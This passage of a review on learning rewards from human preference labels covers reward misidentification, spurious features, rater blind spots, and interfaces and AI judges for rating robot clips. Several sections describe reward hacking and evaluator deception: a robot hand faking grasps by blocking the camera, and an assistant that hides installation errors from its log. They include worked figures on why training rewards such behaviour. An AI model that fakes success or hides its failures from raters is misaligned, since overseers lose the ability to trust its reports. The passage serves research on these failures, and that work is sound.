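The high test accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The test trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random actions, so in many pairs one robot was probably much clumsier than the other. A reward model can rank such pairs correctly without learning exactly what the task requires. *Event2Reward* (2026), a paper on robot rewards, reports that its model averaged 95% accuracy at telling successful trajectories from failed ones across ten tasks, but similarly cautions that accurate ranking doesn't by itself ensure a useful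 reward for training.

### The spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the true reward depends partly on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the robots in the training data approached from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the two positions instead of the distance. The signed difference is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other.

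Count positions in front of the mouth as positive and positions behind it as negative. The numbers here are only an illustration.

| Position of the spoon | Signed difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | 20 | 20 |
| 5 cm in front | 5 | 5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | 10 |

For the first three positions, "smaller is better" gives the same order whichever column the model uses. The orders differ only for positions behind the mouth, and the training data contained few examples of those. The signed difference keeps decreasing there, so the learned reward function rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

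The spoon's position matters to the task, but the reward model related it to the reward in the wrong way. Even an attentive rater couldn't have prevented this just by choosing correctly, because hardly any training clips showed what happens behind the head.

In the other tasks, the Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast, and the Itch Scratching agent turned the last part of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tip near the itch.

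### Irrelevant inputs, wrong answers and hidden food

Tien and colleagues varied the setup in several ways to find out what makes misidentification worse. One cause was *distractor features*, inputs to the reward model that don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, these included joint angles and speeds. Fast-turning joints were slightly more common when the reward was high, so the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight.

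A small weight can matter a lot once an agent starts training. Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 points per unit of joint speed. If speeds in the training data differ by at most 2 units, joint speed changes the reward by at most 0.2 points, too little to affect many comparisons. But an agent that learns to spin at 100 units earns 10 points for its speed.

Removing all the distractors greatly improved the Reacher agent, which performed worse almost in proportion to the number that remained. In Feeding, removing them didn't appear to help, since the main error involved the position of the spoon.

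The researchers also simulated imperfect raters, using four of the five kinds in Lee and colleagues' *B-Pref*. Agents generally did much worse, even when the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. With raters who erred more often on close pairs, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. The reward model was at least as accurate as with perfect labels, but the agent did far worse. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than another with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons.

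Raters who skipped pairs did more damage here than in the *B-Pref* experiments. The tasks and training methods differed, so it isn't clear why.

In another test, the reward model for Feeding received no information about the food, such as how much had fallen on the floor, but the program that gave the labels still took the food into account. The agent trained on this reward model brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the information. The task was still possible without that information, because an agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

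The 0.97 is much higher than the 0.60 in the main experiment, so other details of the setup must also matter a lot. The gap between 0.04 and 0.97 is still hard to dismiss.

The hidden food in Feeding is the reverse of a missed collision. The program that produced the labels had information about the food that the reward model lacked. The model had to fit the labels using its other inputs, and it gave extra weight to a joint angle and to parts of the robot's actions. When raters overlook a collision, the reward model may have exact collision data from the simulator, but the labels provide too little signal for it to learn to use that data.

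### Fixes that didn't work

Using more labels helped in Feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks.

| Task | Success with 780 labels | With 7,140 | With 52,326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Feeding | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The reward model received less new information than the number of labels suggests. The labels increased 67-fold, from 780 to 52,326, but the number of trajectories rose only from 40 to 324. If none of the new trajectories goes behind the head, thousands of new comparisons won't reveal the error.

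Larger reward models didn't reliably help either. Penalizing the agent for moving away from the situations in the training data made the results worse. The researchers also collected new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, but the agent still performed poorly after 50 rounds of 10 new trajectories each. New comparisons can help, though, as they did in Pong, where they prevented the endless rallies.

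In the Itch Scratching task, performance improved greatly when the reward model was given an extra input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. The model's existing inputs, including positions and forces, already contained enough information to determine this, but the model had failed to combine them correctly.

No person labeled anything in these experiments. The main results show that misidentification can happen even when the labeler sees everything and always chooses correctly. Limits on human perception add further error, which the experiments don't measure. The researchers also chose tasks that exhibit the problem, so the results can't show how common it is. In Half Cheetah, a running task in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest set of labels.

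### Red boxes and calm water

Later researchers planted coincidences in the data to see whether reward models would rely on them. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same color. They then swapped the colors and checked whether the reward model still preferred the robot that handled the larger cube.

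The table gives the results for reward models that received camera images. In the last two columns, one reward model learned all four tasks together. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two.

| Task | One task, original colors | One task, colors swapped | Four tasks, colors swapped | Four tasks with reasons, colors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
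| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 5% for Pull means the reward model almost always preferred the robot with the smaller cube, because that cube now had the color that was correct before the swap. Reward models that received measurements instead of images often did better, with 54% on Pick and 99% on Push after the swap. Whether a reward model relies on a spurious feature therefore depends partly on which feature is easier to extract from its inputs.

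Training the reward model on several tasks together helped because color no longer predicted the right answer across all of them. Adding a reason for a choice, such as "the cube is larger", helped further. The software converts the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation of a trajectory. It then trains the model to predict the choice from differences along that direction and discourages the use of other differences.

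A program generated both the labels and the reasons, so the reasons were always true and relevant. Human raters can only give reasons based on what they noticed, so a rater who missed a collision won't mention it.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six tasks in a simple grid world. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in the training data goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A reward model that learns this shortcut will reward an agent for standing still anywhere.

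The other three tasks used coincidences of place and color. For instance, most of the keys the agent had to fetch were yellow during training, but they could be any color in the test.

Standard reward learning sometimes found the right goal and sometimes learned the shortcut. In a task where the agent also had to avoid lava, it averaged 8.7 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The researchers' method, which chooses the most informative trajectories and ranks them all, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. They describe the statistical evidence for an improvement as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on one of the six tasks. Because results can vary so much between runs, a single successful run is poor evidence that a set of labels is free of shortcuts.

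### Why a coincidence gets any weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out mathematically when an irrelevant feature receives weight. They studied a way of training chatbots directly on comparisons, which uses the same formula as the reward models here. Take one relevant feature, such as a robot's distance from obstacles, and one irrelevant feature, such as the brightness of the clip. When the differences in score are small, their result implies that

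$$\text{weight on brightness} \;\propto\; V b - C a$$

Here *a* is the average difference in distance from obstacles between the chosen and rejected clips (chosen minus rejected), and *b* is the average difference in brightness. *V* is the average squared difference in distance, and *C* is the average product of the two differences. *C* is positive if the clip with more distance is usually also the brighter one.

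If distance and brightness are unrelated, *C* is zero, and the model gives brightness weight whenever the chosen clips happen to be brighter. Moya and colleagues call this *mean spurious bias*. In the other mechanism, *correlation leakage*, the chosen clips are no brighter on average, but brightness usually increases with distance. The model then gives brightness a negative weight, because clips with more distance would be expected to be brighter and the chosen clips are not.

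The two terms can also cancel, leaving brightness with no weight, if the chosen clips are brighter by exactly the amount that their extra distance would predict. For small differences, this happens whenever raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly and the model has all the features they use. Moya and colleagues' warning that more data of the same kind won't remove the error therefore applies when raters depart from the formula. Raters who miss some collisions depart from it because no single collision penalty fits their answers, and the model can then give weight to features they never considered, such as brightness.

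Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain that when two features always occur together, the data can't be used to separate their effects. Even perfect raters can't solve this problem. If every large box is red and every red box is large, a model that rewards size and one that rewards redness make identical predictions.

Moya and colleagues' theory covers shortcuts, but it assumes that changing an irrelevant feature alone would leave people's preferences unchanged. That isn't true of raters who use speed as a stand-in for gentleness and choose the slower robot.

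One proposed remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of examples that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature. Ties push the reward model toward giving that feature no weight. For agent clips, researchers could make a tie without asking a rater by rendering the same trajectory twice with different table colors. The remedy worked in experiments with language models, but those experiments don't appear to have included clips.

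Ties from raters are riskier than ties made with known edits, because a rater may call two clips equal only because they missed a collision. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, found that researchers can get similar benefits from fewer ties by choosing them carefully, for example by picking pairs that the current model scores very differently. This was reasonable because they made their ties with known edits. With ties from raters, the same rule could pick the missed collisions first, since a model that had learned a collision penalty would score those clips very differently. Commenters on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a blog post about the original method, agree that the method can't correct for anything the best available judgment misses.

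### Has anyone traced a learned error to a blind spot?

No published study appears to have measured what raters missed in clips of an agent, trained a reward model on the same raters' answers, and shown that the missed features caused the model's errors. Lyu and colleagues recorded what people overlooked but didn't train a reward model, and Tien and colleagues traced errors in reward models without using human raters.

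We can't tell from labels alone whether a rater missed a collision or saw it and didn't care. In *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans (2022) treat finding out whether an option has an attribute as a separate task from deciding how much that attribute is worth.

Researchers who run choice experiments have tried to separate inattention from indifference statistically. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* explains that the standard model gives every attribute a weight for every person, even one the person ignored. The alternative sorts people into groups and sets the weights of the attributes each group ignored to zero. But this method can wrongly count people who are indifferent to an attribute as having ignored it. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, estimates of how many people had ignored each attribute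 fell when the model also allowed people's preferences to differ.

Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017) used eye tracking to record where people looked as they chose between coffees with different prices and sustainability labels. Some of the labels that people seemed not to have looked at also had no influence on their choices, which comes close to showing that a lack of attention caused the zero weight. But in all of the researchers' analyses, price still influenced the choices of people who seemed to ignore it. A similar study of clips could wrongly count a collision as missed if the rater saw it from the corner of their eye, or worked out from a wobbling bottle that the robot had hit it.

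## What happens when an agent is trained on what raters can see?

Suppose raters can't tell whether a gripper has grasped a cup or only closed in front of it. This hardly matters while the agent still moves at random, because perhaps 1 clip in 100 shows a fake grasp and raters can judge the other 99 correctly. But training makes high-scoring behavior more common, and that includes fake grasps that raters score as real.

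Suppose the reward model gives 2 points to anything that looks like a grasp and 0 to an obvious miss. If the agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a real grasp, trying for one earns 0.8 points on average. If it can fake a grasp in 90% of attempts, faking earns 1.8. A learning algorithm that raises the average reward will push the agent toward faking, until about 90% of its clips show a fake grasp. Raters who are as good at spotting fakes as they were before will then mistake a fake grasp for a real one in most clips, up from 1% of early clips.

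Training can worsen any labeling error if the behavior raters mistakenly reward is easier than the intended behavior. The algorithm tries many variations and keeps the ones that score well, so it tends to find behavior that looks better than it is.

An agent can also move into situations that no rater has judged, as the simulated robot did when it put a spoon behind a patient's head. Raters would probably object if they saw that, but they will approve of a convincing fake grasp when they see one.

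### The hand in front of the camera

In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because a single camera view hides depth, raters rewarded what looked like a grasp.

Some hand positions earned more reward than others, and the learning algorithm made those positions more common. OpenAI described such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the agent could learn them without intending to deceive the raters or even knowing anything about them.

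The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. OpenAI says this addressed the problem, but its announcement gives no figures on how often raters mistook fake grasps for real ones before or after the change.

An AI judge can have the same effect. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator to show an agent solving a maze, using an AI model's verdicts as the reward. The generator learned to make videos in which the agent moved confidently along plausible but wrong paths.

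### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an agent does. They describe two ways in which training can go wrong:

- *Deceptive inflation* means making results look better than they are. The fake grasp is an example.
- *Overjustification* means paying a cost to make good behavior visible. For example, a robot might stop to turn every cup toward the camera, which shows that its grip is firm but wastes time.

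Both definitions compare the trained policy with the best possible one. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as raters see it. E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate what the policy does, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

With unlimited comparisons and perfect training, the agent ends up with the policy that looks best to raters. If this policy isn't truly the best, it has a lower true value than the best policy but looks at least as good, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so raters overestimate this policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues' main theorem is therefore that a policy trained on partial views shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both whenever it isn't truly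 the best.

In one of their examples, a software assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a program that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure from the log loses 1 more in this version of the example.

If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. In the table, the CUDA installation is assumed to work half of the time. The last two columns show how good each policy looks to a rater who sees such a log and thinks there is a 50% or 90% chance that the assistant hid a failure.

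| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a trusting rater (50%) | Value to a suspicious rater (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

Hiding errors looks best to the trusting rater, although honest logging is better. When an installation fails without a trace, this rater gives equal weight to two explanations, a sensible stop worth 1 point and a hidden failure worth −5, and so scores it −2 when the true value is −5. Training on the suspicious rater's answers would produce honest logging. With these numbers, training switches from producing hidden errors to producing honest logging when the rater's suspicion reaches about 83%.

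But a rater's suspicion can also make the assistant perform worse. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is still worth 1 point. The suspicious rater values that at −4.4 because it looks like a hidden failure. The rater correctly values trying and logging the error at −2.5, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, because the assistant gives up 3.5 points to show that it isn't hiding anything.

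### What raters believe about the part they can't see

These results assume that a rater's beliefs about the hidden part depend only on what the rater sees, not on which policy produced it. For example, the trusting rater above stays at 50% even after the assistant starts hiding every error.

Lang and colleagues also consider the opposite case, a rater who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. For this rater, the average gap between apparent and true value disappears. If the assistant always tries CUDA and hides its errors, the rater knows that a log without CUDA means the attempt failed, and so values the policy at 3.0, its true value. They call this case unrealistic, but real raters could narrow the gap by learning an agent's habits.

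Designers could instead build the rater's beliefs into the software that learns the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their examples where the standard method had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the software can't learn from the rater's comparisons whether the rater values those two cases differently.

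Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs in this much detail. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling only what raters believe about a few features that matter to them. In the robot hand example, if designers know the rater thinks the hand grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, rather than that the hand's actual position is good. A flexible enough model of those beliefs doesn't have to be exact, and Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model to build it. Their work is theoretical, and they haven't tested the idea on people.

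Lang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the same events always give the rater the same information, so it covers a collision that happens off camera but not one that raters notice 30% of the time. Lang and Forré's model fits missed collisions better because it also covers raters who have a complete view but misjudge it.

### When preference training removes motion

The best measurements of this kind of drift come from studies of video generators, where no agent chooses actions. Several groups have found that training on preferences can make generated videos more static.

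In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of five-second videos and trained a generator directly on their choices. Current generators make clean slow-motion videos, but often produce errors such as distorted limbs when there is more movement. People who choose the cleaner video will therefore often choose the one with less motion, even if they don't dislike motion.

The table shows how much motion there was in generated videos before and after training, as measured by an automatic metric, *dynamic degree*. Scores are comparable only within a row because the generators and test prompts differed between rows. The other rows come from *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026).

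| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Before | After ordinary training | After corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | People | 83.7 | 72.6 | 84.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Automatic scoring | 42.5 | 32.6 | 43.3 |
| Su and colleagues | A fixed reward model | 68.1 | 27.8 | 86.7 |

Only the experiment in the first row used people's choices directly. On a second set of prompts, the drop in that experiment was smaller, from 84.2 to 80.3. Ordinary training on these choices also improved the videos' visual quality and their match to the prompt.

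People seem able to see when motion is missing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, showed 25 people edited videos next to copies in which repeated frames made the movement choppier. People preferred the smoother version in 96% of votes when the change was mild and 98% when it was stronger.

An automatic score that combined several common quality measures favored videos with less motion. Given the original and three versions with less motion, it ranked one of those three highest in 97% of cases, compared with 75% for a random choice. When the researchers trained a video editor on this score, motion fell by 61%. VideoReward, a reward model for video, picked a version with less motion 76% of the time, about the same as a random choice.

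People may also prefer more motion when it doesn't come with obvious errors. In *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), ten people compared 40 pairs of videos. A method that produced more motion received 67% to 78% of their overall preferences, depending on the generator. The researchers also asked which video had more motion, which may have made the raters pay more attention to motion.

These results suggest that raters' preference for motion depends on which videos are paired. People notice and prefer the fuller movement when two videos differ only in motion, but they often choose a still, clean video over a lively, flawed one, and the label doesn't record why.

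Wu and colleagues corrected this by making both videos in a pair from noisy copies of the same real video, which gave them similar motion. That alone raised the score from 72.6 to 80.0. The rest of the improvement came with labeling each one-second segment separately. In more than 60% of pairs, each video won at least one segment, which a single verdict per pair would have hidden.

Yang and colleagues gave the preferred video less weight in training when it had less motion than the rejected one. Their corrected version also used a different automatic judge, so the weighting may not explain the whole improvement. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) instead added about 10,000 pairs that taught the ranking model to prefer videos at normal speed over artificially slowed ones.

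Such corrections can create a new shortcut if the reward model learns that more motion is always better. Li and colleagues gave their reward model information about the changes between frames and trained it to reject both reduced motion and random jitter. Training a video-editing model with this reward model raised the amount of motion by only 1%. Without the jitter examples, the reward model could no longer reliably distinguish real movement from shaking.

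### What fresh labels can correct

Collecting new labels during training lets raters object when an agent starts doing something strange. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* recommends this because training on early labels alone led to the endless Pong rallies.

However, the labels in that Pong test came from a program with access to the true score. The test shows that a reward model needs labels on the agent's new behavior, but not that people would have judged that behavior correctly. They probably would have in this case, because a rally in which nobody scores is easy to notice.

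Su and colleagues provide further evidence that a fixed reward model goes out of date. As they trained a video generator on one, the generator's reward scores rose while its motion and image quality fell. They avoided this collapse by repeatedly updating the reward model on the generator's latest videos, using preferred real videos as a reference. When they kept updating the reward model but removed some of the safeguards that kept the generator close to real videos, the motion score fell from 83.7 to 16.7 within 100 training steps. The updates didn't use new human judgments of the generated videos, so this experiment can't show how much fresh ratings would help.

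New labels can't correct an error that raters keep making. If raters can never tell a fake grasp from a real one, they will still choose the fake about half the time in 10,000 new comparisons. OpenAI's method collected new comparisons as the agent's behavior improved, yet the simulated hand still learned to fake its grasps. Raters needed the white lines because more clips from the same camera would not have given them the same information.

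Even if raters catch some fakes, the robot may still earn more by faking. The robot described earlier succeeds at 40% of real grasps and 90% of fake ones. If raters detect 10% of the fakes, they will prefer the real grasp in all of those comparisons and in half of the others, or 55% overall. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a fake grasp is then worth 1.8 points, only 0.2 less than the 2 points for a real one. Faking still earns about 1.6 points per attempt, compared with 0.8 for trying a real grasp. Raters would have to detect about half of the fakes before real grasps earned more, and more labels at the same detection rate wouldn't change that.

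New comparisons may also become less informative as training goes on. Once the agent fakes nearly every grasp, most new pairs of clips show two fakes, and a rater's choice between them can't teach the reward model that a real grasp is better.

The same limit applies when raters treat slowness as a sign of care, because each round of training produces more slow robots, and the raters approve of those too.

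New labels could still help if raters learn from experience. A rater who sees a cup still on the table after several apparent grasps may start to doubt the next grasp. But if the rater can't tell real grasps from fake ones, they will doubt the real ones too, and the agent may learn to waste time holding every cup up to the camera.

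## What helps raters notice more?

OpenAI's researchers could add white lines to expose the fake grasps because they already knew that raters were misjudging depth. Usually nobody knows in advance what raters will miss, so researchers have tried more general remedies, from interfaces that highlight unusual features to AI models that judge the clips. Few of their experiments measured whether raters noticed more, and most measured something related, such as how consistent the labels were or how well the trained agent performed.

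### Pointing out unusual features

The most direct test with robot clips is the second can-moving experiment by Lyu and colleagues. Half of the 42 participants saw plain videos side by side, and the other half used FARPLS, an interface that adds information from the simulator.

FARPLS puts buttons under the videos for key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can. Hovering over a button shows a picture of that moment, and clicking it loops that part of the video. The software also finds the feature on which each trajectory differs most from the average and charts how unusual it is. The charts can show things that aren't visible in a video, such as contact force.

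Each rater judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. The researchers used the repeats to measure *label consistency*, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again.

| Average result | Plain videos | FARPLS | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | Yes |
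| Confidence in own labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Sense of having missed details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |

FARPLS users were more consistent, repeating about one more answer in every ten. They also found it easier to decide what to judge by, but they took 39% longer, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12.

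The charts and buttons may not account for all of the improvement, because FARPLS also changed the order of the pairs and gave feedback. People with plain videos saw the pairs in random order, while FARPLS began with clips that differed widely, so its users soon learned what range of behavior to expect. After each repeated pair, FARPLS displayed praise for people who repeated their earlier answer and suggested a break to those who didn't. This feedback could have made them more careful even if they ignored the charts.

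Consistency is different from accuracy. A rater who notices the faster robot's collision only on the second showing, and changes their answer, is less consistent but more accurate than one who never notices it and chooses the faster robot every time.

The extra information may distract raters from the video, since a rater who is reading a chart isn't watching the robot. When Lyu and colleagues asked FARPLS users whether it kept them from seeing more details in the videos, the average answer was 3.86 out of 7, and answers varied widely. The charts also highlight what is unusual, which may not be what matters. One participant wanted to know how severe each collision was, because some do no harm.

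Raters sometimes overrule a score they are shown. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true total reward displayed above it, to use as a tiebreaker when they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them still rejected the clip with the higher total because the robot looked clumsy.

### Comparing groups of clips

Raters who see only two clips at a time know little about what else the agent does. Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface that arranges up to about 200 clips in a circular chart, with similar behavior close together. The rater selects two groups, watches the clips in each, removes any that don't belong and chooses the better group. The software then pairs clips across the two groups and labels every pair according to that choice, so one choice produces eight labels if the larger group has eight clips.

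Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning used this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison for 21 minutes each, in varying order, to teach Hopper to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more labels with the group interface. Measured against the task's true reward, 10.8% of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons. Robots trained with group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with ordinary comparisons, but with only ten people this difference was not statistically significant. Participants valued the overview and control that the group interface gave them, but some found it more demanding to use.

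Raters did less judging than the number of labels suggests, because they never compared most of those pairs individually. If one robot in the better group stumbles and the rater doesn't remove it, the software will label that clip as better than whatever it is paired with. Group comparison could make it easier to overlook a fault in a single clip, even though it helps raters see what good and bad behavior look like overall.

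The paper also reports that the trained agents earned 69.34% more reward, but this result comes from simulated raters that chose which groups to compare by looking up the true rewards, which a person can't do. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of labels, the advantage over ordinary comparison was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### Asking for reasons

Having to give a reason can make people more accurate, as it did for the crowdworkers in *RobotArena ∞*. But written explanations take time, and software can't easily use them.

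In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people compared two simulated drives by the same car, then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their preference. The software used both answers to estimate how much each feature mattered to them.

In a pilot with a few people, the researchers estimated β, the number in the Bradley-Terry formula that describes how closely a rater's choices follow their true preferences. They estimated 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with the extra question. At these values, if one drive is better by half a point, people choose it 69% of the time with comparisons alone and 94% of the time with the extra question.

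The question may not have caused this improvement. The software chose pairs that differed in only a few features to make the question easier to answer, and such pairs are probably easier to compare anyway. Participants thought the question helped, rating its effect on their comparisons at 6.0 out of 7. In a later laboratory study, people preferred the driving that the software learned from the richer answers.

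A list of features may remind raters to check something they would otherwise overlook. Naming a single feature helped in the experiment with the robot carrying coffee. But a list can only include features its designers thought of.

Torne and colleagues avoid that limit by letting raters name their own criteria. Across four real and two simulated tasks, their robots did 38 percentage points better than robots trained on simple success signals or overall preferences. This may not mean that raters noticed more, because the robots also learned differently, with each policy receiving a separate score for every criterion instead of a single total. Raters also won't name a criterion they never think about, such as spills.

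### Teaching raters to follow the formula

Some errors occur because people don't judge the way the formula assumes they do. Researchers usually respond by improving the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change the raters' answers.

The experiment used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' earlier work. One group of raters got help judging clips by partial return, which is a clip's total reward. Another got help judging by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. A third group got neither kind of help. The table shows whether raters' choices moved significantly closer to the intended formula.

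| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes | No |

The first method isn't practical, because the software can calculate these numbers only if it already has the true reward. The last method, rewording the question, is the easiest to use. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version meant to make raters judge by regret asked which path "reflects better decision-making". The version for partial return asked about "immediate outcomes" and had a small effect.

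Wording can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places. The researchers asked people which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping they would consider where the van was likely to end up. Instead, their choices moved significantly toward the formula that scores the quality of each decision.

Teaching people to calculate regret in one game and then testing them in another may have failed because it was tiring. People taught to use regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to use partial return. In the new game, untrained people's choices fit regret better than the choices of people trained in partial return fit partial return. It may therefore be easier to adopt a formula that suits people than to train them to follow one that doesn't.

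Answers that fit a formula better don't always produce a better reward. When the researchers taught people to use partial return and tested them in the same game, rewards learned from their answers led to good driving less often than rewards learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, since with partial return several different rewards can fit the same answers.

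A more basic objection is that training may change what raters express, instead of helping them express what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that training changes only how people turn their goals into choices, not the goals themselves. This answer is reasonable in the game, where everyone learned the same rewards and the researchers could check the result. With a robot in someone's kitchen, nobody has the true reward to check against, so it would be hard to tell whether training had removed an error or suppressed a real concern.

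The objection is stronger for partial return than for regret, which is closer to how people already judge. But neither kind of training helps raters notice more. Raters could already see the whole map in the game, and the training changed only how they used what they saw.

### Using hesitation to find doubtful labels

Researchers can also look for labels to check or discard, instead of trying to change how raters judge. In the experiment with pairs of AI-generated images, the number of times people looked back and forth between the images predicted their confidence better than their response time did.

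Gaze switches have a small advantage over response time on another measure that Papadopoulos and colleagues report. Given a random pair of one confident and one unsure choice, the number of switches correctly distinguishes them about 70% of the time, compared with about 66% for response time. An eye tracker may therefore add little to a timer, which costs nothing. Combining all the gaze measures predicted confidence less accurately than the switches alone (62.4% compared with 66.1%).

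Both methods detect doubt, so they can miss errors made by confident raters, such as one who never saw the robot hit a bottle and had no reason to hesitate. Doubtful labels are also more likely to involve clips that are nearly equal, and mistakes about similar clips can do less harm than mistakes tied to a feature. Discarding doubtful labels could therefore remove many fairly harmless errors and leave the worst ones in the data.

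Gaze might be more useful for checking whether a rater looked at a particular event. If the simulator records a collision in the left-hand clip while the rater is watching the right-hand one, the software could replay that moment before accepting an answer. This wouldn't catch every miss, because people can look at something without noticing it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), which is about people missing AI edits in photographs, describes two stages in which something first attracts the viewer's attention and the viewer then recognizes it. Gaze data are much better evidence for the first stage than for the second.

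### Can AI models catch what people miss?

*Vision-language models*, which interpret images or video as well as text, can check every clip without getting bored. But to make up for what human raters miss, they would have to detect small events and make different mistakes from people.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recordings of robot attempts from 14 sources. Each model classified each attempt as a success or a failure. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure gives equal weight to successes and failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

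The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. They did much worse when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that required precise contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to label the attempt a success. Raters made the same mistake with the fake grasps, so one of these models might have missed them too if it had been added as a second judge.

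Small differences are also hard to judge in direct comparisons. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models two still images from attempts at the same task and asked which was closer to success. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a smaller model on successes and failures of the robot policy it would judge, and it reached 93.6% accuracy.

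This seems to conflict with *FailBench*, where models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than most general-purpose ones. The results probably differ because *FailBench* tested those models on robots and tasks unlike the ones in their training data, while Sudhakar and colleagues mostly tested theirs on familiar tasks. For example, the larger model from *RoboReward* (2026) came first on that paper's own benchmark but scored only 0.62 in *FailBench*.

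Special training also requires someone to label the successes and failures. People did this for the real robots in Sudhakar and colleagues' experiments. If the labelers can't see that a grasp is fake, a model trained on their labels can learn to accept it too.

Models make some mistakes that people probably wouldn't make. In one example in *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but 2 out of 5 to a robot that opened the drawer. *VISOR* (2026) reports that models sometimes called an attempt successful when the robot arm had handled the wrong object. In *RoboWorM* (2026), which used generated robot videos, models also had trouble judging physics and telling whether different camera views agreed.

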